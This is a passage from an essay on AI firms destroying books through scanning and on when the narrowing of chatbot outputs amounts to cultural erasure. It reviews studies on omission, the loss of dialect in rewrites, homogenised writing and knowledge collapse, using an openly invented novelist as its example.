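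The microfilmers did more harm in one respect, because they took books out of research libraries, whereas the bulk buyers mostly take what is for sale. The bookseller who cancelled some orders estimated that 80 per cent of the books sold to bulk buyers had sat online for 15 or 20 years and were almost certainly headed for "the Dumpster or donation". Those bound for the dumpster would have been destroyed anyway, and the sale left behind a digital file. However, readers cannot consult that file as they could the microfilm.

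### A loss that nobody can trace

Hana Lee Goldin, who writes about information literacy, argues in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* (2026) that secrecy sets destructive scanning apart from earlier destruction of books. People could recognise the earlier destruction, whether the cause was a conquering army, a censor or a leaking roof. Destructive scanning is harder to recognise because it looks like ordinary trade. Middlemen place the orders, sellers seldom know where the books are going, and no record shows which titles were destroyed. The public therefore cannot prove a loss or hold anyone responsible for it. Goldin adds that if the only surviving text of a book is inside a company's system, nobody outside the company can check whether a summary of it is accurate.

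Her claim that no record exists is too strong. Alsup's order mentions the catalogue that Anthropic made, and the company also kept the scans, though there is no public record. Nobody can restore a catalogue that burned with its library, but Anthropic could publish its own at any time, and libraries could compare it with their shelves.

Quiet destruction is also not as new as she suggests. Baker accused libraries of a "slow betrayal of an unknowing nation". Dealers have long sliced up rare volumes to sell the illustrations, as The Next Web points out, and even Simon concedes that publishers routinely pulp unsold books. The scale is mainly what has changed. Two million books in six months would be about 11,000 a day, and at that pace nobody is likely to look at each one.

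Her point about checking is the strongest part of the argument, and it applies to the rarest books. If a chatbot misdescribes *The Da Vinci Code*, any reader can open a copy and find the mistake, but readers can't check its description of a book that nobody else can open.

Even a complete public list would miss some losses, because such lists record editions, not individual copies. SmarterArticles cites library guidance on the evidence a single copy can carry, such as bookplates, owners' signatures and booksellers' pencil codes. If Edith Marrow's own copy of *The Saltmarsh Road*, with her corrections in the margins, went to a scanning contractor, the list would not distinguish it from any other copy. The page images might preserve her handwriting, but someone would have to notice it.

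### Uses that nobody foresees

In ArtsHub's *AI companies are destroying old and rare books*, Deakin University philosopher Patrick Stokes accepts that libraries have to weed their shelves, and that scanning an unwanted book might be better than throwing it out. His first objection is that nobody can tell what a copy will be useful for. Medieval scribes who wrote on vellum, which is made of animal skin, could not have guessed that historians would one day test its DNA to learn about farming and trade routes. Even a perfect photograph of every page would not have preserved that DNA.

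How much weight the objection carries depends on how many copies are left. Suppose that each copy of a book has a 10 per cent chance of lasting another two centuries, and that the copies' fates are independent. If n copies exist now, the chance that at least one will last is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each copy of a book independently has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of 100 copies survives is above 99.99 per cent, and pulping one lowers it by about 0.0003 percentage points. With two copies, pulping one lowers the chance from 19 to 10 per cent, and pulping the last copy lowers it to zero. Independence is an optimistic simplification, because several companies working through the same ISBNs could each take a copy of the same scarce edition within a few months. Stokes's argument is therefore a strong reason to spare the last few copies of a book but hardly any reason to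 spare a copy of a bestseller, and he says much the same about mass-market paperbacks.

Stokes's second objection is that Anthropic destroyed the books to make sure its actions were legally protected, which he says is not a good enough reason. The timing makes this motive doubtful, because Alsup's ruling came in June 2025, more than a year after the project began. Goldin observes that cutting the books solved a financial problem first, since loose pages can be scanned far faster than a bound book. The company's lawyers may have anticipated the legal argument, but cost is enough to explain the choice. Someone who shares Stokes's view could reply that saving money is no better a reason.

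Motive is also the weakest part of the comparison with book burning. Censors burn a book to stop people from reading it, and they go after the other copies too. A company that buys a book wants the text and keeps it, so it can still provide the text later. But unlike censors, who know which book they are burning, a company that buys books by the pallet may be so indifferent to individual titles that it pulps the last copy of one and never finds out.

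### Four cases

The considerations so far point in different directions, and their weight changes with the circumstances. The table applies them to four cases.

| Case | Can people still read the work? | Can anyone undo the loss? | Would the public know? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common paperback, pulped after a private scan | Yes, in other copies | Yes, by buying another copy | Probably not | Training data |
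| Last copy, pulped after a public scan | Yes, in the scan | No, for the physical evidence | Yes, if the scan has a catalogue entry | Preservation and access |
| Last copy, pulped after a private scan | Only inside the company | Only for the text, if the company releases it | Probably not | Training data |
| Library book, scanned unharmed and used for training | Yes, on paper | There is no lost copy to replace | Yes, if the library announces it | Access and training data |

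The common paperback best matches the documented events. The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book* quotes a BBC interview in which Stuart Manley of Barter Books in Northumberland said the world "no longer needs five million copies of The Da Vinci Code". Calling the destruction of one such paperback the destruction of a book confuses the copy with the work. Somebody may miss out on a cheap second-hand copy, which was one of the Amazon worker's complaints, but the same is true when a charity shop throws one away.

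Tanselle's argument applies fully when a library pulps the last copy of a book after publishing a scan. This destroys the book for an editor who wants to examine the paper or look for traces of how the printer worked, because that evidence is permanently lost. It does not destroy the book for ordinary readers, who can still read the story, perhaps more easily than before. Other institutions can also store the file, so its survival does not depend on a single owner.

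The critics' comparison is closest to the truth when a company scans the last copy of a book, pulps it and keeps the scan private. While the file stays private, nobody outside the company can read the book, just as if it had burned. The company could restore access by releasing the file, but only if the file still exists. Anthropic intended to keep its library forever, yet companies fail and change their plans, and legal agreements can require deletion. Goldin notes that Anthropic will delete its pirated files under the settlement. That term does not cover the scans of purchased books, but it shows that a private library can lose files for reasons unrelated to their value. The trained model could not replace the file, because people can extract almost nothing of a book that appears only once in the corpus.

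Training a model on a book does not by itself destroy any copy. Harvard's scanned library books now form a public corpus for training models, and Google has scanned more than 40 million books without destroying them, according to Washington Monthly. These books may still lose their provenance and distinctive features in training. But the training could be identical, token for token, for a book whose last copy had been pulped, so what makes that case worse must be the loss of the paper copy and the limits on who can read the scan.

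A book can also be destroyed without being used for training. According to Alsup's order, Anthropic used two subsets of the print books it had bought, each "just a fraction" of the total, to train two models. Some of the books it cut up and pulped may therefore never have been used to train a model.

A critic who wants to compare training itself with destruction therefore has to show that models displace reading. This is the fourth premise of the critics' argument, and it is close to what Lanier feared when he warned of "only one book". If people asked chatbots instead of opening books, works could fall out of use even if every copy survived. Physical copies could eventually be lost too, without any scanning, because a library short of space might discard books that nobody borrows. This outcome is speculative. It would also happen slowly, and people could reverse it at any point before the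 last copy was gone, whereas guillotining a book cannot be reversed.

### When scanning saves a book

Most books that disappear do so through neglect, which gives defenders their best argument. Suppose the only remaining copy of *The Saltmarsh Road* has been in a dealer's damp storeroom for twenty years. Nobody will ask for it by name, because nobody remembers Edith Marrow. A buyer who wants every book regardless of merit may be the only customer it will ever have. Courts have accepted a version of this argument. In the litigation over Google's scans, Alsup recounts, they recognised as fair the libraries' use of digital copies as insurance against losing the printed ones.

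The argument works only if someone outside the company can find and read the scan. Otherwise the text has moved from a storeroom where nobody looked at it to a server that outsiders aren't allowed to access. Those libraries could consult their copies when a book went missing, but nobody outside Anthropic can consult its copies.

US law makes this condition hard to meet for recent books. Alsup's ruling on the purchased books relied partly on the lack of evidence that the company had shared its scans with anyone outside it, so a company that posted its scans online would lose part of its defence. It would probably need the rights holder's permission to share a book still in copyright, but it could give a public library its scan of a novel from 1894, because the copyright has expired.

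A company could do more before it cuts anything. Amazon's staff already scan each barcode, so they could check the number against library catalogues at the same moment and set aside any edition with only a few known copies. Those books could go to a scanner that photographs a bound volume in a cradle. SmarterArticles gives prices of up to about £1.50 a page for this slower work. If one in every thousand of two million books were that scarce, and each had 300 pages, the bill would be

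2,000 × 300 × £1.50 = £900,000

The proportion is a guess, but even if the true figure were several times higher, the cost would be modest for a company that spent tens of millions of dollars on the books. Publishing the catalogue would cost even less, and would let librarians see which scans to ask for and outsiders test Anthropic's statement that it does not destroy rare books.

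## When does a narrowing of outputs count as cultural erasure?

Chatbots' answers vary less than human writing does, and critics who speak of cultural erasure fear that this will push many books out of the culture even if every copy survives. To call a narrowing erasure, a critic has to say what the answers should have included and why, because some variety can be lost without harm, and varied answers can still leave out the same people every time.

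### A definition in six parts

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, drew up a definition for this purpose. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds software for handling human language.) They looked at how researchers in linguistics, law, media studies and computing had used the word, and concluded that anyone alleging erasure has to specify six things:

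- the *target*, meaning the person, group, work or idea that has gone missing
- the *object of analysis*, where the critic looks for it, such as a chatbot's answers
- the *base knowledge* that the object ought to reflect
- the *background conditions*, which are injustices or bad habits that the object should not repeat
- an *alternative* that would repeat them less
- the *de-emphasis*, or how the object plays the target down compared with the alternative.

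Their main example is a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The alternative is to say that police officers shot and killed him. The base knowledge is the original article, and the background condition is the media's habit of obscuring police responsibility. If the article had not reported who fired, nobody could fault the summary for leaving it out.

Now suppose that Edith Marrow, the invented author of *The Saltmarsh Road*, belonged to an invented school of women who wrote about fishing villages in the 1890s. Anthology editors ignored them and printed men who wrote about the same villages. A reader asks a chatbot for ten novels of English fishing life from that decade, and every novel it lists is by a man. The table compares this case with the general charge that training erases books.

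| Component | The reader's list | The general charge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Marrow's school | Books, or what is distinctive about them |
| Object of analysis | The chatbot's answers to such requests | Often unclear: the corpus, the model or its answers |
| Base knowledge | Novels on the subject from the 1890s | Usually unstated |
| Background conditions | Anthologies that ignored these women | Usually unstated |
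| Alternative | Lists that include some of them | Usually unstated |
| De-emphasis | Their absence | Lost features or missing credit |

Filling in the blanks differently can change whether a narrowing counts as erasure. If the reader had asked for the decade's best-selling novels, the base knowledge would be sales figures, and a list without Marrow might be correct.

The alternative is the hardest part to supply. Liu and colleagues examined nine papers on erasure in language software and found that few specified one. One paper measured how often a model completes "I am from" with a given country's name, then compared that rate with the country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the two should match, when one could equally compare the rate with the country's share of the model's users.

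A list of ten novels has to leave something out, so a critic needs to say how often *The Saltmarsh Road* should appear. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, defines three standards that could settle this. Under the strictest, every item is equally likely. If 200 novels fit the request, each belongs in one list in twenty, and the chance that 100 independent lists would all omit a particular novel is

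0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. One list without Marrow therefore proves nothing, but a hundred would be good evidence that the model falls short of this standard. The weakest standard asks only that every item has some chance of appearing, so a model would pass if it named her once in a billion requests. The third gives each item a weight that suits the task. A list of languages might follow the number of living speakers, for example, but a historian would want dead languages too. Novels could be weighted by sales, influence or merit, and no count of a chatbot's answers can show which of these is right.

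Under this definition, a model can narrow its outputs without erasing anything. Models compare time to a river so often that it counts as a strong narrowing, but nobody has historically suffered because writers failed to compare time to a weaver or a thief. A chatbot could also erase Marrow's school without narrowing its outputs, by varying its lists endlessly but never including the school.

The target of erasure can be one person. Liu and colleagues give the example of an automatic meeting summary that leaves out an employee whose contributions have often gone unnoticed. A chatbot that retells Marrow's plot without naming her is similar, so the definition can cover lost provenance as well as lost features. It does not cover the destruction of physical books, because pulping a book does not produce an account that plays anything down. Liu and colleagues apply the definition only to outputs,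 though they say that researchers could also examine how developers select training data, which would include the quality filters.

### Omission and simplification

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can erase a culture. *Omission* means never mentioning the culture, and *simplification* means presenting a caricature of it.

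To test for omission, the researchers told Google's PaLM 2 model about an interest, such as art or museums, and asked which city to visit. The 280 answers included no city in eight of the world's 22 regions, including West, East and Central Africa, Central Asia and the Caribbean. Southern Europe appeared in 49 per cent of answers. Northern Europe was also prominent, but every recommendation there was London. North Africa came up in only about eight answers, which named five different cities.

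To test for simplification, the team had the older PaLM model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and paid raters to mark the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were Western, and nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least often were in Africa or Asia. For African cities, 21 per cent of descriptions mentioned culture and 20 per cent mentioned the economy. One of the five prompts asked directly about the city's culture, so if the model answered that prompt as asked, it hardly mentioned culture in response to the other four.

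The raters did their work in December 2022, and both models are long out of date. The alternative is also implicit, but Liu and colleagues infer that Qadri and colleagues wanted models to give as much cultural information about poorer countries as about richer ones. That standard is reasonable for describing a city but less obviously right for recommending one, since a good adviser might well recommend Paris to somebody who likes museums.

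Omission and simplification can also describe what happens to books, although the study did not look at any. A chatbot that never lists *The Saltmarsh Road* omits it, and one that presents it only as a quaint dialect novel simplifies it. Researchers could count omissions by machine, but someone would have to read the novel to detect simplification.

### Rewriting regional English

When a model rewrites a text, the original supplies most of what the definition requires. It is the base knowledge, and a version that keeps the writer's expressions is an obvious alternative. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, with some American English for comparison. Five small open models rewrote every text under three instructions, which gave 22,350 outputs. Software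 then used a list of 108 expressions typical of these varieties to check whether they had survived. "Kindly do the needful", for instance, became "Please complete the task".

The paper's headline result is that models erased 10.26 per cent of these markers on average. When asked to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, individual models erased between 3.5 and 20.5 per cent. Yet the paper also reports that the models removed 1,657 of 3,120 markers, or 53.1 per cent, under the same instruction.

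The gap probably arises because the lower figures average over all 1,490 texts, including those with no marker to lose. The corpus contains only 624 markers, so at least 866 texts have none. For someone who writes "kindly do the needful", the relevant figure is 53 per cent.

Models erased 71.5 per cent of expressions of politeness and social standing, compared with 56.3 per cent of grammatical markers and 37.1 per cent of vocabulary. Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions reduced the average erasure rate by 29 per cent. If that reduction applies to the 53 per cent, more than a third of the markers would still disappear. Some of the markers that remained lost their cultural meaning. With this instruction, one model more often kept "kindly" as ordinary politeness, without the deference to a superior that it conveys in Indian English.

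Navneet and colleagues did not ask speakers of these varieties what they thought of the changes, and some people who ask for a more professional email presumably want "revert back" removed. The texts were also short and everyday, but the study suggests that an editor who asked such a model to tidy up *The Saltmarsh Road* would probably lose much of the fisherman's dialect. Readers could still compare the edited version with the 1894 text, whereas if a novelist tidied her draft this way before publication, they would have no original to compare it with.

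### Do people who write with AI write more alike?

The critics' fourth premise was that readers increasingly encounter books through models. A broader version is that models are also changing what people write.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that style has become more uniform on Reddit, in scientific papers and in college admissions essays. It describes a feedback loop in which people absorb a model's habits and pass them on in their own writing. It attributes the narrowing partly to next-token prediction, which it says smooths over outliers. That claim is hard to square with the mathematics of the training objective, but the loop would work just as well if post-training caused the narrowing. The trend data are limited because a website's style can change for many reasons, and some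 of the recent text may have come straight from a model.

Experiments can isolate the effect of the assistant. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people each write an argumentative and a creative essay, with five minutes for each. Some worked alone. Some had either Claude or ChatGPT comment on their draft in 50 words or fewer. Others had both assistants, each with its own role, such as one for imagination and one for structure. The researchers then extracted the main ideas from every essay and measured how similar they were across writers.

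| Help | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

The difference between no help and one assistant was statistically significant but small. The difference between one assistant and two was not significant, so the evidence that a second assistant preserves variety is tentative. Even if it does, the cause could be the second model or the division of roles. Both kinds of help raised the essays' quality scores, but GPT-5.2 assigned those scores and was also one of the assistants. People who let a model write whole paragraphs might converge more than these writers, who only got comments.

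Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, report much larger effects. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 existing student essays in three ways, and GPT-5 score the results. No student worked with AI, so the study shows what happens when a student hands over a finished essay and accepts the rewrite unchanged.

Rewriting reduced the variance in the essays' coherence by 68 to 78 per cent. When asked only to improve the essays, the model raised the coherence of the weakest third from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and that of the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. Few teachers would object to that. The number of viewpoints, however, varied more between essays than before. The depth of argument varied less when the model was asked to improve or rewrite an essay, and more when it was asked to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments.

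The finding closest to the critics' concern is about structural originality. The average score of the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while that of the 505 least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Some movement towards the middle is normal when researchers pick out extreme scores. Still, the pattern fits the rest of the evidence, and it means that the overall average can improve while the most distinctive writers' scores fall.

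### Knowledge collapse

Small effects could grow if each generation learned from the last one's narrowed writing. Peterson calls this *knowledge collapse*, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. The second kind of narrowing matters for books because, on his account, a novel in an archive where nobody thinks of looking is effectively lost.

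He explores the idea in a simulation where knowledge is a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI's sample, or do nothing. The AI's samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes more than two-fifths of the curve. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more the closer their sample brings public knowledge to the truth, and they learn from earlier rounds which kind of sample pays better. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge covers the full range.

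Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge p and the truth q by the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

which is 0 when the two curves are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. After nine generations the distance was 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 if they were half price. His best-known result, that a 20 per cent discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth, comes from the first two figures before rounding. For the half-price case he gives a ratio of 3.2, but his own distances imply more than 4.

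The simulation shows that collapse is possible under these assumptions, but Peterson also reports conditions that limit it. If the AI leaves out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the middle, the effect is minimal. Without new generations, the tails thin out but the damage does not keep growing. Collapse is also milder if people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable. This last safeguard looks weak for books, because readers can hardly recognize the value of novels they have never heard of.

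The assumed cut-off looks too severe for factual subjects, where Wright and colleagues found that the variety of models' claims has been rising. But they also found that larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones, so larger models will not necessarily match the variety of a web search.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models another route to collapse. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to common knowledge. When an AI gives them good advice, they make less effort, and common knowledge stops growing. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), a summary from MIT, describes the extreme case, in which useful general knowledge gradually disappears. A literary equivalent would be a critic who settles for a summary of *The Saltmarsh Road* and never writes the essay that would have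 led others to read it. Even perfectly varied answers from the AI would not prevent this loss.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but points out that the result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which the model's creators did not measure. It also argues that their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge is increasingly hard to defend.

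### What would show that chatbots displace reading

Peterson illustrates the choice people face with the example of reading a whole book or reading a language model's two-paragraph summary. His simulation assumes this choice and does not test it. The two writing experiments did not test it either, since they did not measure what people read. Counting how many people read summaries would not be enough to test it, because some of them would never have opened the book and others may go on to read it.

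Suppose 1,000 people read a chatbot's summary of a famous novel. Of the 300 who would otherwise have read the book, half no longer do, while 5 per cent of the other 700 become curious and read it. The novel loses 150 readers and gains 35. For a forgotten novel like *The Saltmarsh Road*, perhaps none of the 1,000 would have read it anyway, so at the same 5 per cent rate it gains 50 readers and loses none. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why summaries threaten well-known books more than forgotten ones, which are in danger because chatbots don't mention them.

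Researchers could use library loans to test both effects. If universities gave students access to a chatbot at different times, researchers could compare the change in loans at universities that already had it with the change at those that did not yet. They would need to count popular and rarely borrowed titles separately, because total loans could hold steady while the rarely borrowed titles lost their few readers.

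### Three objections

Some narrowing removes errors, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge in their study of which climate solutions models favour. Post-training is meant to make answers more accurate and less toxic, and both goals reduce the range of likely outputs. Under the six-part definition, a model that stops producing an invented plot for Marrow's novel erases nothing, because that plot is not part of the base knowledge. But this reasoning applies only to questions that have wrong answers. Leaving Marrow's school out of a list of novels does not make the list more accurate.

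Publishing and literary canons also narrow. Peterson notes that Christian scribes copied approved texts and neglected others, so we know the teacher Basilides only through writers who denounced him. After the Second World War, people worried that a few television channels would make everyone alike. These precedents are a strong objection to blaming models for Marrow's obscurity, which anthologists caused long before. They are a weaker defence of the chatbot's list, because Liu and colleagues count repeating an old injustice as erasure.

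Models may also repeat a narrow selection of works faster. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a journalist who asks ChatGPT for candidates for the best film of all time and then writes the article himself. His article passes any test for AI writing, but the model chose the films, and other writers and chatbots may draw on the article in turn. The paper acknowledges that much the same happens when journalists all rely on Google's top results, but argues that the difference is how cheap such articles have become to produce. Researchers could count the titles on reading lists from chatbots, publishers and university courses to find out whether the chatbots' lists are in fact narrower.

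Defenders can also say that models bring readers to obscure and untranslated books. A chatbot can discuss a novel that no shop stocks with a reader who doesn't know its language. Peterson's account of the internet is a reason for caution, because recommendation software often kept promoting popular products even though obscure ones had become far easier to find. Retrieval, which gives models web pages to consult, has a similar limit. Wright and colleagues found that it helped more with some countries, such as the United States, because the pages about those countries were more varied, and many languages lack such sources.

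The objection is strongest for translation. A machine translation might flatten a novelist's dialect as thoroughly as the small models flattened Indian English. That is a loss if a good human translation exists or would soon have appeared. But if no publisher was ever going to translate the novel, even a flat version gives its author readers she would not otherwise have had.
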